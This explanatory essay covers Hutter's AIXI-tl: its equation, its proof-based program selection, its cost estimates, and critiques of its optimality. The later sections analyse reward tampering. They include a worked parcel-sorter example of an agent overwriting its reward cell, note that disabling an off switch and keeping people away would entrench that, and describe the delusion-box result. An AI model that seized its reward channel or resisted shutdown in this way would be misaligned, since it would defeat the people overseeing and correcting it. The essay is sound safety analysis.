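# AIXI-tl and the risk that automated search finds a simple, dangerous agent algorithm

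## The worry and the ideas it rests on

AIXI-tl is a design for an artificial agent, which here means a program that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions. Marcus Hutter introduced it in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) as a computable stand-in for AIXI, an ideal agent that no computer can run. Its code would fit on about a page, but it takes an enormous amount of time to run. Choosing a single action takes on the order of t·2^l computing steps, where l and t are limits on the length and running time of the programs it considers. Raising l by one bit doubles the number of steps. At l = 300 bits, or about 37 characters of text, 2^l already exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe.

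AIXI-tl interests people in AI safety because it is short, though nobody fears AIXI-tl itself. If a page of code is enough for a general agent, and nothing on the page concerns human welfare, then general competence may not require a large store of knowledge or anything resembling humane goals. Some writers, mostly in online forum discussions, worry that an automated search could find a different short agent that also runs fast, and that its finders would run it before anyone knew how to make it safe. Parts of this worry rest on theorems and parts on guesswork, and separating them requires a little of the mathematics behind AIXI.

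### Agents, rewards and program length

In each cycle of Hutter's setting, the agent outputs an action, and the environment, meaning everything outside the agent, returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's only task is to maximize the sum of its rewards over its lifetime. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, in which the reward could be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Nobody tells the agent the rules. It has to learn from experience which actions lead to reward, and for that it needs a way to predict an environment it has never seen.

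The method of prediction relies on program length. The entry *Kolmogorov complexity* on the forum LessWrong defines the term as the size of the shortest description of some data. More exactly, it is the number of bits in the shortest program that outputs the data. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a tiny complexity, because one line of code can print it. A recorded string of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity close to a million bits, because a program that prints it has to be about as long as the string itself.

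Anyone can set an upper bound on the length of the shortest program for an agent by writing one and counting its bits, but no general method proves that a program is the shortest. A claim that some agent "fits on a page" is therefore always a claim about an upper bound. The count also depends on the programming language. A page of 3,000 characters comes to 24,000 bits at 8 bits per character, but a bare machine would also need an interpreter to run it. Switching between two general-purpose languages adds at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a translator. This hardly matters for a million-bit object, but the translator could be larger than a page of code.

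### Solomonoff induction

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a way to predict any sequence by using every program that fits the data so far and giving shorter programs more weight. A program's weight is the chance that random coin flips, fed as input to a universal machine (a computer that can run any program), would spell out that program. For a program of n bits this chance is 2^−n, so a 3-bit program gets weight 1/8 and a 5-bit program gets 1/32. To predict the next symbol, the method adds up the weights of all the programs whose output matches the sequence so far and calculates what share of that total goes to each possible continuation. It then drops any program that gets the symbol wrong, and the rest keep their relative weights.

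Solomonoff proved that this works well. His proof assumes that the data come from a computable probability distribution μ, which the predictor doesn't know. The squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities, added up over an endless sequence, have an expected total below ln 2 · K(μ) plus a constant, where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ. If that program is 1,000 bits long, the bound is about 693 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the errors must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge on the true probabilities.

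Nobody can compute the weights exactly, because some programs run forever without producing any output and no general procedure can identify them in advance. One can only approximate the weights from below, without knowing how close the approximation is.

### The AIXI equation

AIXI joins this kind of prediction to the choice of actions. In Hutter's 2012 notation, the action in cycle k is

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \left[ r_k + \cdots + r_m \right] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, =\, o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

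The symbols are:

- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a_i$, $o_i$ and $r_i$ are the action, the observation and the reward in cycle $i$.
- $U$ is the universal machine, and $q$ is a program for it that plays the part of the environment.
- $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m$ means that $q$, given those actions, outputs exactly those observations and rewards.
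- $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, so that $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight.
- $\sum$ adds up over the possibilities written beneath it, $\max$ takes the largest value that any choice of action gives, and $\arg\max$ picks out the action that gives it.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all environment programs that would produce a certain history, including the part that has already happened. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the end. Then, for each future cycle, a sum averages over what the environment might return and a maximum selects the best action.

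Suppose, for example, that only two environment programs fit everything so far and the agent has two buttons. Under the 3-bit program, the left button always gives a reward of 1 and the right button gives 0. Under the 5-bit program, left gives 0 and right gives 3. With one cycle to go, the weighted reward is 1/8 × 1 = 4/32 for pressing left and 1/32 × 3 = 3/32 for pressing right. AIXI presses left, although the right button might give three times as much reward. If that possible reward were above 4, AIXI would press right.

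If the agent has two cycles and starts with left, the first reward reveals which program is the true one. After a 1 it presses left again, for a total of 2; after a 0 it switches to right, for a total of 3. Weighted, that comes to 2/8 + 3/32 = 11/32. Starting with right comes to 1/8 + 6/32 = 10/32. A fixed plan to press left twice would be worth only 8/32. The gap between 8/32 and 11/32 is the value of learning. The formula includes it without a separate instruction to explore, because the second maximum is inside the first sum.

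No computer can evaluate AIXI because, like Solomonoff induction, it sums over infinitely many programs. AIXI-tl avoids this problem by considering only programs within the length limit l and the time limit t. Among the programs whose forecasts of their own reward are supported by a proof, it selects the one with the highest forecast and takes the action that program outputs.

It is less settled than the equation suggests how well AIXI would perform if it could exist. In 2000 Hutter proved that its predictions converge along the history that actually occurs. He pointed out that they need not converge for histories that other actions would have produced, so an agent may be quite wrong about a button it never presses. He expected and argued that AIXI is "universally optimal", but did not prove it. He also thought that the choice of universal machine made only a slight difference. In *Bad Universal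 Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that it can make a large one. They used a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. The choice of machine determines which environments count as simple. If the measure uses a different universal machine from the agent's, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable agent can score arbitrarily close to the maximum for some choice of the measure's machine. This weakens the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. It does much less to weaken the claim the worry rests on, which is only that a very general agent can have a short description.

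### The worry as five steps

Laid out in order, the worry runs as follows:

1. Short general agents exist.
2. Some short agent is also fast enough to run.
3. An automated search could find it.
4. People would run it without adequate safeguards.
5. Its goals would by default conflict with ours.

These five claims are a reconstruction from scattered remarks, and no one who made those remarks should be assumed to accept all five. The claims are also more closely related than the numbering suggests, because a search that found a short, fast, general agent would establish the first three at once. Without such a result, each needs its own evidence.

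Much of the confusion about this topic comes from treating "simple" as a single property. An agent can have a short program, need little computation to run, or be easy to find, in almost any combination. Kolmogorov complexity measures only program length. A contributor to the forum thread *Does Kolmogorov complexity imply a bound on self improving* points out that replacing a machine's enormous number of artificial neurons with an incomparably larger number adds only a few bits to its description. The larger machine would, however, need far more computation to run. Levin complexity does count running time, but it adds only the logarithm of that time to the program length, so 2^100 steps add just 100 bits.

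A program can be short and fast to run but still hard to find. A 128-bit encryption key is only 16 bytes long and a computer can test one in well under a second, yet finding the right key by trial takes about 2^127 attempts on average. A page of code might contain 24,000 bits, which allows 2^24,000 possible texts, roughly a 1 followed by 7,225 zeros. Blind enumeration will never get through them. Hutter found AIXI-tl by doing mathematics. Training routinely finds modern neural networks that run on a manageable amount of computation, but they are not short, because they contain billions of learned numbers. The worry requires a single program that is both easy to find and practical to run. Shortness helps the search because it leaves fewer candidates to try, but a long program could do just as much harm.

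### What supports each step, and what would test it

The idea that short general agents exist has the best support. Hutter wrote in 2000 that many AI researchers believe intelligence is a matter of combining many methods with much explicit knowledge. He disagreed because his own model was simple and seemed "to serve all needs". His later survey points to the short rule z → z² + c, which generates endlessly intricate fractals, to show that complicated behavior can have a simple source. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), a writer on AI risk, describes AIXI as a way to build a superintelligent AI from "unlimited computing power and one page of Python code". Both men are describing agents with unlimited computing power. AIXI-tl, whose computation is limited, gives the idea its firmest support because its guarantee is a theorem, but its running time is also the plainest reason to doubt the next step in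 the argument.

The worry probably depends mainly on whether any short agent runs fast enough, which is an open question. Hutter thought that removing the factor 2^l without losing universality would "probably be a very difficult task". He conceded to researchers he disagreed with that, in practice, designers should reduce the computation by supplying special-purpose methods from the start, probably many of them. Each method adds code, which suggests that making an agent faster tends to make its program longer. *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, an extract from a mailing list on artificial general intelligence that Hutter keeps on his website, includes both sides of the disagreement. One contributor objects that AIXI-tl essentially tries every program up to a given length before choosing the best, which makes it a poor way to build anything. Another replies that the exponent may be much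 smaller than most people believe, small enough to allow human-level intelligence on silicon. He calls this his estimate, and the extract has no calculation to support it. MC-AIXI, a program that approximates AIXI using random sampling and a restricted set of environment models, gives better evidence than either opinion because people have run it and measured its performance.

The idea of automating the search goes back to the same 2000 paper. After describing AIXI-tl's brute-force enumeration of programs and proofs, Hutter suggested heuristic search, genetic algorithms and advanced theorem provers as cleverer replacements. He also remarked that his theory had reduced the AI problem to "(mere) computational questions". He meant this as encouragement, but someone worried about safety can read it as a warning, because a better algorithm sometimes answers a computational question suddenly. Three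 cases bear on this step. The first is a thought experiment about a program that lists all other programs and tests each for intelligence. The second is an imagined solver that makes hard mathematical searches easy, which would also change what counts as fast enough to run. The third is real. Automated searches have already found learning algorithms, and we can examine what they found and how much human help they had.

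Whether people would run such a program carelessly is a question about institutions, and no theorem will settle it. In a 2012 survey, Hutter, who invented AIXI, imagined a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain "let loose in our society" and wrote that some questions about its behavior demanded rigorous investigation "before risking this experiment". Nothing obliges the next person with a promising program to be as cautious, and a short program is easy to copy, which makes it hard to withdraw. The natural test is how developers have handled powerful systems so far.

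The only goal in AIXI's equation is to maximize the sum of its rewards, so whatever sets those rewards is the agent's only connection to anything people care about. Yudkowsky writes of an "(evil) superintelligent AI". Hutter is less certain. He expected that an AIXI robot would probably improve itself, and he listed manipulating or threatening its teacher among the ways it might get more reward. But he left open whether pure reward maximizers would be killers or friends, and thought many of the answers would depend on upbringing.

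If a full description of human values takes millions of bits, which seems plausible although nobody has measured it, then a program of 24,000 bits cannot contain one. It could still learn about those values. Hutter showed that AIXI needs no built-in knowledge, because a teacher can present facts in the first few cycles, in any format, and the agent's predictions improve accordingly. But learning what people want would not make the agent share their goals. It would use that knowledge, like any other fact, to raise the sum of its rewards, and if taking control of the reward signal raised that sum further, nothing in the equation would count against doing so. How far this argument applies to an agent that somebody could actually build depends on how the agent represents reward and what means it has of reaching the reward signal.

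## AIXI-tl: the algorithm, its guarantee and its cost

AIXI-tl assumes, as does anyone who thinks AI is possible, that some program of a certain length behaves intelligently when run for a certain time per cycle. If that program has at most l bits and needs at most t steps per cycle, then an agent that runs every program of up to l bits for t steps per cycle, and acts on the best answer, should do at least as well, even if nobody knows which program is the intelligent one. In *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), Hutter regards this idea as well known and compares it to typing monkeys, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The difficult part is recognizing the best answer in limited time.

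In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) first makes AIXI computable by keeping its equation but limiting the sum to environment programs of at most l bits and t steps. The resulting agent takes about 2^l times as long as a planner that already knows the true environment and works through every possible future. That planner is a weak standard of comparison. In chess, it would search all lines of play by brute force, and a player that does this within a reasonable time plays very poorly.

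In AIXI-tl, Hutter instead applied the limits l and t to the agent programs that compete to choose the action, and left the environment programs unrestricted. An agent program can use any method, including rules of thumb, stored knowledge and notes from earlier cycles. This makes the competition much stronger, but AIXI-tl then needs a way to compare programs that have nothing in common.

### Why the programs must not overstate their prospects

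The natural score for an agent program p is the reward that AIXI would expect if p took over now and chose every action until the end:

$$V_{km}^{p\xi}(h) := \sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)} \left[ r_k^{pq} + \cdots + r_m^{pq} \right]$$

Here h is the history before cycle k, and q ranges over all environment programs that fit h. The term $r_i^{pq}$ is the reward in cycle i when p interacts with q, and ξ stands for the weighted collection of environments. Hutter leaves out the division by total weight because that weight is the same for every p and so cannot affect the ranking.

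No computer can calculate this score, for the same reason that no computer can run AIXI. Each program therefore has to supply its own estimate. In every cycle it outputs a proposed action together with a number $w_k^p$, its claimed reward. Hutter calls a program a valid approximation, written VA(p), if its claim never exceeds its true score. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\mathrm{VA}(p) \;\equiv\; \forall k\;\forall h:\;\; w_k^p(h) \,\le\, V_{km}^{p\xi}(h)$$

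The inequality must hold in every cycle and after every history, including histories that other programs brought about. It limits claims only from above. A program can understate its prospects by any amount, and one that always outputs w = 0 is automatically valid, because rewards in this construction are never negative. (Chess scores of +1, 0 and −1 would have to become something like 2, 1 and 0.)

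Without the validity condition, a very short program could always press the first button and output w = 10^100, and AIXI-tl would follow it in every cycle unless another program output a larger number. AIXI-tl would select programs only by the size of the number they output, so its actions would be arbitrary.

The true score is uncomputable, so AIXI-tl cannot check a program's claim directly. Instead, it admits a program only if a formal proof shows that the program is valid. Provably valid programs exist because a computer can approximate the score from below. A program can run environment programs for a fixed number of steps and claim the sum of the weighted rewards found so far, since the full sum cannot be smaller. With enough steps, programs of this kind can push their claims as close as one likes to the best achievable score. A program can also verify its own claim in each cycle and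 output 0 whenever the verification fails, which makes its validity easy to prove from its structure.

### The procedure

The algorithm needs three limits: l and t as before, and l_P, the maximum length of a proof. In Hutter's order, the steps are:

1. Write out every binary string of length l_P and read each one as a proof in a fixed system of formal logic. Keep every program p for which one of these strings proves VA(p).
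2. Discard all programs longer than l bits.
3. Put a timer on the rest. If a program has not produced an action and a claim within t steps of a cycle, stop it and substitute a claim of 0 and an arbitrary action.
4. Start the first cycle.
5. Run every remaining program on the history so far, letting each continue from its own earlier work.
6. Select the program with the highest claim.
7. Take that program's action.
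8. Receive the observation and reward.
9. Start the next cycle and return to step 5.

The first three steps happen only once, before the agent has seen anything of its environment.

The two-button example from the previous section shows how the selection works. With one cycle to go, pressing left has a true score of 4/32 and pressing right has 3/32. Suppose four programs are competing:

| Program | Action | Claim | Valid? |
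|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | 4/32 | yes |
| B | right | 3/32 | yes |
| C | right | 1 | no |
| D | left | 1/32 | yes |

Program C fails at step 1. Among the other three, A has the highest claim, so AIXI-tl presses left. Now suppose that A, or the shortest proof of its validity, is one bit too long. Only B and D remain, and AIXI-tl follows B because its claim is higher. It therefore presses the worse button, even though D proposed the better one.

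### What the theorem guarantees

In his optimality theorem, Hutter proves that AIXI-tl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program p that has length at most l, takes at most t steps per cycle, and for which VA(p) has a proof of length at most l_P. He defines this phrase to mean that in every cycle, after every history, AIXI-tl's claimed reward is at least as high as p's. This follows directly because AIXI-tl runs every such p and adopts the highest claimed reward among the programs it runs.

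He adds that, roughly speaking, if some computable program solves some or all of the problems of AI, then AIXI-tl solves them too. If some program outperforms humans, AIXI-tl will too, given a very large constant factor of extra time. This rough version is stronger than the theorem, which compares the agents' claims and not the rewards they actually collect.

Any existing AI system becomes provably valid if a claim of 0 is attached to each of its actions, and the theorem then covers it if it fits within the limits. But the theorem then guarantees only that AIXI-tl's claim will be at least 0, which is no guarantee of good performance. For a useful comparison, the system needs high claims and a proof that they are never too high. Hutter acknowledges that some programs may produce good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to justify them. He doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity,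 choosing a good action can be completely separate from justifying it, but he concedes that the justification may not translate into an estimate of reward. Other programs may be valid but have no proof of their validity, or only one that is too long.

Another weakness is that AIXI-tl may switch programs from one cycle to the next, while the score behind a claim is calculated as if the same program chose every later action. Hutter compares this to replacing a chess player mid-game. The newcomer usually finds it hard to continue the old strategy, though switching to a better player between games does no harm.

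Switching between programs can reduce reward without violating the theorem. As an invented example, suppose the environment is known, so the weights play no part, and program X begins a two-cycle plan that would earn 10 in the second cycle. In the first cycle X claims 10, and AIXI-tl follows it. In the second cycle X claims only 2, which is a valid understatement, while program Y claims 3 and would earn exactly 3. AIXI-tl switches to Y and collects 3, although X alone would have collected 10. The theorem still holds because AIXI-tl's claim was at least as high as X's in both cycles.

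### What it costs

The theorem gives two bounds on computing time. The proof search runs once and takes on the order of l_P² · 2^(l_P) steps. Each cycle after that takes at most t · 2^l steps, and can take fewer because AIXI-tl runs only the programs that survived the proof search.

To get a feeling for the cost per cycle, take l = 100 bits, t = a billion steps and a machine that performs 10^18 steps per second. On that machine a single candidate program would finish in a billionth of a second. But 2^100 is about 1.27 × 10^30, so a cycle takes about 1.27 × 10^39 steps, or 1.27 × 10^21 seconds. That is roughly 4 × 10^13 years for one action, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The following table repeats this arithmetic for other values of l, ignoring constant factors and counting 8 bits to a character:

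| Limit l | Longest program, as text | Time per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 30 bits | about 4 characters | about 1 second |
| 50 bits | about 6 characters | about 13 days |
| 100 bits | about 12 characters | about 4 × 10^13 years |
| 300 bits | about 37 characters | about 6 × 10^73 years |
| 24,000 bits | 3,000 characters, a full page | about 10^7,208 years |

Faster hardware barely helps, because a machine a thousand times faster could raise the length limit l by only 10 bits without taking longer. That is little more than one character of text.

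The proof search takes even longer. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, which describes a related construction by Hutter, explains the bound on the search time. There are about 2^(l_P) strings to check. A proof of length l_P contains at most on the order of l_P formulas, and checking each takes at most on the order of l_P steps. In AIXI-tl, l_P will typically be much larger than l, because a proof about a program has to include a description of the program. If l_P were only 1,000 bits, the search would take about 10^307 steps, or 3 × 10^281 years on the same machine. For any realistic number of cycles, this one-time search takes far more steps than choosing all the actions. Storing the surviving programs would avoid repeating the search, but the list might have about 2^l entries, and an agent that included it would no longer be short.

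Hutter's discussion of encrypted messages shows that AIXI-tl's set-up can require an infeasible amount of computation. RSA, a standard encryption method, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a large public number. The rule for decrypting a message is short, so AIXI would need very little information to learn it. Applying the rule without the factors is extremely slow, but this does not limit AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. AIXI-tl could in theory find the factors once, during its set-up time, but no practical amount of time would be enough. Hutter considered it one of his key insights to separate how much an agent must observe from how much it must compute. This separation makes the theory elegant, but it also allows an infeasible computation to be treated as an easy problem.

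He thought AIXI-tl could be implemented directly only for toy environments, at best. MC-AIXI can run only because it does not enumerate all programs.

### The length of the code and the limit l

The length of AIXI-tl's own code is easy to confuse with l, the maximum length of the programs it runs. When people call AIXI-tl simple, they mean that its own code is short.

Informal estimates of that code range from one page to about 300 lines. A contributor to the forum thread *Computation complexity of AGI design* puts the best general agent at "a few hundred lines of C code". At 40 characters a line, 300 lines come to 96,000 bits, four times the 24,000 bits of a 3,000-character page. These are guesses about how a competent programmer would write the code, and they may leave out a good deal. Hutter notes that an implementation would need first-order logic, a definition of a universal machine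 within that logic and a proof checker. The programmer could probably import much of this from a library, but the library's bits would still count toward the program's length.

The theorem bounds the size of the agent at the order of log(l · t · l_P). This describes only how the size grows with the three limits, because the code consists of a fixed part plus the limits written as numbers. Limits of 100, a billion and 1,000 take about 47 bits in total. Raising l from 100 to a million adds 13 bits to the code but multiplies the bound on the time per cycle by 2^999,900.

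AIXI-tl can match an intelligent program only if l is at least that program's length, and nobody knows how short an intelligent program can be. If AIXI-tl's code fills a page, it is 240 times longer than the longest program it would consider at l = 100 bits, yet running the programs up to that length would already take 4 × 10^13 years per action. A neural network with a billion learned 16-bit numbers is 16 billion bits long, unless a shorter program can generate the same numbers. Setting l that high would barely lengthen AIXI-tl's own code.

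### Is the guarantee only about brute force?

A critic in the *Computation complexity of AGI design* thread calls the proof of AIXI-tl's optimality "trivial, uninteresting, and utterly useless". The critic argues that AIXI-tl is basically brute-force search, so the theorem amounts to the claim that nothing beats brute force at general problem solving. That could be true only if the solver knew nothing about the problem and could learn nothing from a failed attempt about where to look next. The critic replies that real problems contain many clues, and that even a general preference for solutions that respect the second law of thermodynamics would give a program an advantage. The critic concludes that it is trivial to build something better than AIXI-tl for the real world.

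One contributor to the thread replies that AIXI-tl is "a true self-optimizing search" and is brute force only in the trivial sense that all search is. The contributor also thinks the theorem shows that AIXI-tl is smarter than the human brain. Another participant objects that this holds only if one ignores a slowdown factor of 2^L, where L is the length of a program that emulates the brain. The first contributor denies that the factor has this form.

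Hutter's own account supports the critics on how much computation AIXI-tl needs. His theorem includes the factor of 2^l, and a brain emulation could be among the programs considered only if l were at least its length. He describes the proof search as blind and exhaustive, and sees his contribution as the criterion for selecting among the programs.

The critic is less convincing about clues. AIXI-tl does not assume that problems lack structure. Its scores give more weight to simpler environments, and the programs it runs can themselves learn from failed attempts. A program with built-in thermodynamics is as eligible as any other, provided it fits the limits and has a short enough proof of validity. The charge of brute force therefore applies to how AIXI-tl finds its programs, not to the programs themselves. It is easy to build an agent that beats AIXI-tl in the same amount of computing time,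 but much harder to say what would beat it if its extra time is not counted.

Built-in knowledge can still give a rival an advantage that extra computing time doesn't remove. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes this point about AIXI, which has unlimited time. It argues that agents that start with a good deal of knowledge about Earth will do better here, and that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. This is because the score averages over every environment that fits the history. In the first cycle almost every environment fits, so there is no particular reason to expect a program made for driving to score highly, even if it is already among the competitors. A teacher could supply the missing knowledge in the first few cycles, but only if the agent survives them. Hutter grants that a robot might work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then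 stop forever before it can learn to recharge. He concludes that such a robot needs some built-in abilities.

For the worry about short, dangerous agents, the most important consequence of the brute-force charge is that AIXI-tl's shortness gives hardly any evidence about whether a short agent can be fast. A program that prints every possible page of text is also very short, but that doesn't show that good writing is simple. Likewise, AIXI-tl's code contains none of the competence of the programs it selects. If every capable agent turned out to be enormous and full of specialized knowledge, AIXI-tl would be just as short and would only need a larger l.

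### How much depends on the universal machine

The scores AIXI-tl uses depend on the lengths of environment programs, which depend on the choice of universal machine. The choice matters little for pure prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when Solomonoff induction predicts a computable sequence, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. The thesis adds that no such result can exist for AIXI.

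As the previous section reported, an unlucky choice of machine can bring AIXI's measured intelligence close to the minimum. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* does this with what it calls a dogmatic prior. The paper starts with any computable way of acting, however foolish, such as always pressing the left button. It then constructs an environment that behaves like the ordinary weighted mixture as long as the agent acts that way, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. Finally, it chooses a machine on which this environment has a program short enough to give it a weight of 1/2, while the ordinary mixture receives only ε/2, for some small ε.

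An agent that keeps pressing left never gathers evidence against the threat, because both hypotheses predict the same observations. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, pressing anything else is worth at most ε/(1+ε). The agent therefore presses left as long as it expects that to bring more than ε. With ε = 0.01, an expected reward of 2 percent of the maximum is enough to keep it pressing left. In a game that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, AIXI could stay with a method that gets every third bit right, even though random guessing would get half right.

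Requiring short translators between such machines and an ordinary one may not exclude them. The translator for this machine needs only 7 extra bits in one direction when ε = 0.01, and its length in the other direction depends mainly on how complicated the ordinary machine and the chosen way of acting are. Any such test also needs a standard for which machines count as ordinary, so someone still has to choose a machine.

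An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The same paper shows that every agent meets this condition in the class of all computable environments, because for any agent and any rival that behaves differently, one can construct an environment that rewards the agent's action forever and punishes the rival's. Hutter's earlier proof that AIXI is Pareto optimal therefore offers no reassurance. The paper concludes that no optimality result for AIXI remains that is both nontrivial and independent of the machine.

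These are theorems about AIXI, but the difficulty also affects AIXI-tl because the validity condition uses the same weights. On a dogmatic machine, a program that departs from the prescribed behavior has a tiny true score and cannot validly claim more, so AIXI-tl will tend to choose programs that follow it. Its optimality theorem remains true, but the claims the theorem compares have little to do with how well an agent would perform by any ordinary standard. One known remedy is deliberate exploration, which can make an agent's average performance approach the optimum on any machine. The known agent of this kind sometimes has to take actions it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

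It is also unclear in what sense AIXI-tl approaches AIXI as its limits grow. Hutter expected its behavior to converge to AIXI's "in some sense". In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) studied programs that give a series of preliminary answers and eventually settle on the right one. They proved that, for at least some universal machines, no such program can find AIXI's choices when its lifetime is infinite and discounted (later rewards count for less). One obstacle is that no program can reliably establish that two actions have exactly the same value, even though either action would then do. The other is that the standard definition of long-run value counts only futures in which the agent survives forever. Such a program does exist if the definition is changed and the agent only has to come within ε of the best value. It is therefore more reasonable to hope that AIXI-tl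 converges to AIXI in value than in actions.

### Variants without a length limit

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2019) describes another way to make AIXI computable, a family of agents called Unlimited Computable AI (UCAI). UCAI has no limit on program length and no fixed timeout for each program.

Katayama's agents keep AIXI's sum over environment programs but write those programs in a language in which every program is certain to finish. Such languages cannot express every possible computation, but they can simulate any machine that stops after a set number of steps, however large. The sum still has infinitely many terms, so the agents compute the value of each action digit by digit, starting with the most significant. Longer programs have smaller weights, so after enough programs the leading digits can no longer change. If one action is ahead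 by 1/4 and all the remaining programs together could shift the difference by at most 1/8, the agent can stop and act.

This method fails if two actions have exactly the same value, because the comparison then never ends. Katayama avoids ties by subtracting a tiny random amount from each program's weight. He proves that the agent can then compute its choice with probability 1, assuming an ideal source of random bits. For the agent without this adjustment, he proves only that it can compute each action's value to any desired precision.

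Whether UCAI is more powerful than AIXI-tl depends on which algorithm is called AIXI-tl. Katayama and the survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) describe l and t as limits on the environment programs, which fits the version that Hutter tried first and then replaced. In Hutter's final procedure, l and t limit the agent programs, and the validity condition refers to an unrestricted collection of environments. Katayama's theorems show that his agents are computable, but they do not establish how UCAI compares with Hutter's final procedure.

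Katayama's agents show that AIXI-tl is not the only construction of this kind with a short description, but they do not make such an agent practical to run. UCAI has to simulate possible environments many times in every cycle, and according to the survey it has the same computation-time problem as AIXI-tl. Katayama points out that his agent can skip long programs once shorter ones have settled the choice, and that under a deadline it could act on the digits computed so far. He writes that the time saved by skipping is unpredictable and depends on the history.

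## What an agent like AIXI-tl would do to get reward, and designs meant to prevent it

If computing time were no obstacle and someone ran an agent like AIXI-tl, its rewards would be its only connection to human welfare. The natural plan would be to send high rewards only when the agent has done something people want, which works as long as the agent has no easier way to get them. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, explain why they expect this plan to fail for AIXI. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its rewards, including the hypothesis that they depend on which key someone presses on a certain computer. Experience will probably lead AIXI to adopt this hypothesis, because it is true. If some course of action would then give AIXI lasting control over its reward, AIXI would find it and follow it. Yudkowsky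 had made a similar argument earlier, according to the forum entry *Delusion Box*.

This behavior is called reward tampering or wireheading. Muehlhauser and Hibbard (2014), in *Exploratory Engineering in AI*, compare it to 1950s experiments in which rats could press a lever to stimulate the reward circuitry in their own brains. The rats pressed it repeatedly and even stopped eating. Tampering differs from exploiting a badly chosen reward. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* mentions a boat-racing agent that collected high rewards by going in circles and so lost the race. Its designers could have fixed that by choosing a better reward, but this doesn't help against an agent that can set its own reward directly.

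### Two hypotheses that fit the same data

Here is an invented example. An agent sorts parcels, and at the end of each cycle an operator types a number between 0 and 1. The computer stores the number in a memory cell, and the agent's program reads its reward from there. By sorting parcels the agent has been earning 0.8 per cycle. Two hypotheses fit everything it has seen:

- **Task:** the reward depends on how well it sorts the parcels.
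- **Memory:** the reward is whatever number the cell contains.

The memory hypothesis and the task hypothesis differ only in the reward they predict if the agent gets the cell overwritten with a 1. Under the memory hypothesis, the agent would receive 1 in that cycle and every later one, whereas under the task hypothesis it would receive 0 in the cycle it used for the experiment and then go back to earning 0.8.

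Let p be the probability the agent gives to the memory hypothesis and n the number of cycles it has left. Sorting parcels to the end is worth 0.8n. Trying the experiment is worth

$$p \cdot n + (1-p)\cdot 0.8\,(n-1),$$

which is the larger amount whenever

$$p > \frac{0.8}{0.2\,n + 0.8}.$$

| Cycles left | The experiment pays if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% |
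| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% |

An agent with a long future should therefore try the experiment even if it considers the memory hypothesis very unlikely. With a million cycles left, the experiment is worth trying unless the program for the memory hypothesis is at least 18 bits (a little over two characters of text) longer than the program for the task hypothesis. The real difference may well be small, because both programs need a model of how the operator judges parcels and differ only in which step in the process from parcel to number they treat as the reward.

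When the agent runs the experiment, it receives the number 1, because its program does read the cell. This refutes the task hypothesis, so the agent has no further reason to sort parcels.

The thresholds are low because the table assumes that a failed experiment loses the agent only one cycle. If the operator would switch the agent off for good after a failed attempt, the experiment is worth trying only when p is above 80 percent, however long the agent has left. The table also assumes that nobody restores the cell afterwards. An agent that could disable the off switch and keep people away from the cell would make both assumptions true, so people discussing tampering often end up discussing power.

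AIXI-tl follows the program that validly claims the highest score. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles and p = 1/2. A program that only sorts parcels has a true score of 800 and cannot validly claim more. A program that tries the experiment has a true score of about 900, so AIXI-tl will follow it if its claim is close to that. This requires an eligible program that can find a way to reach the cell. If the limits are small, there may be no such program, and AIXI-tl would keep sorting parcels, but the same limits would keep it from sorting them very well.

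### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the same temptation in a more general form. They imagined a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. Each of the agent's actions includes a small program, which the box runs on whatever the world sends. The agent sees only the result. At first the box passes everything on unchanged.

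They asked which of four agents would use it. All four plan ahead as AIXI does and differ only in what they try to maximize.

A reward-maximizing agent will program the box to report a reward of 1 forever. Let P be the probability it assigns to having such a box, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth more than P, because it yields 1 whenever the box exists. Not using it is worth less than P·r̄ + (1 − P)·1, where the second term assumes perfect rewards in every world without a box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For the parcel sorter, with r̄ = 0.8, this threshold is 83 percent. The agent may switch much sooner, since the bound overstates the value of not using the box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough to be sufficiently confident that the box exists.

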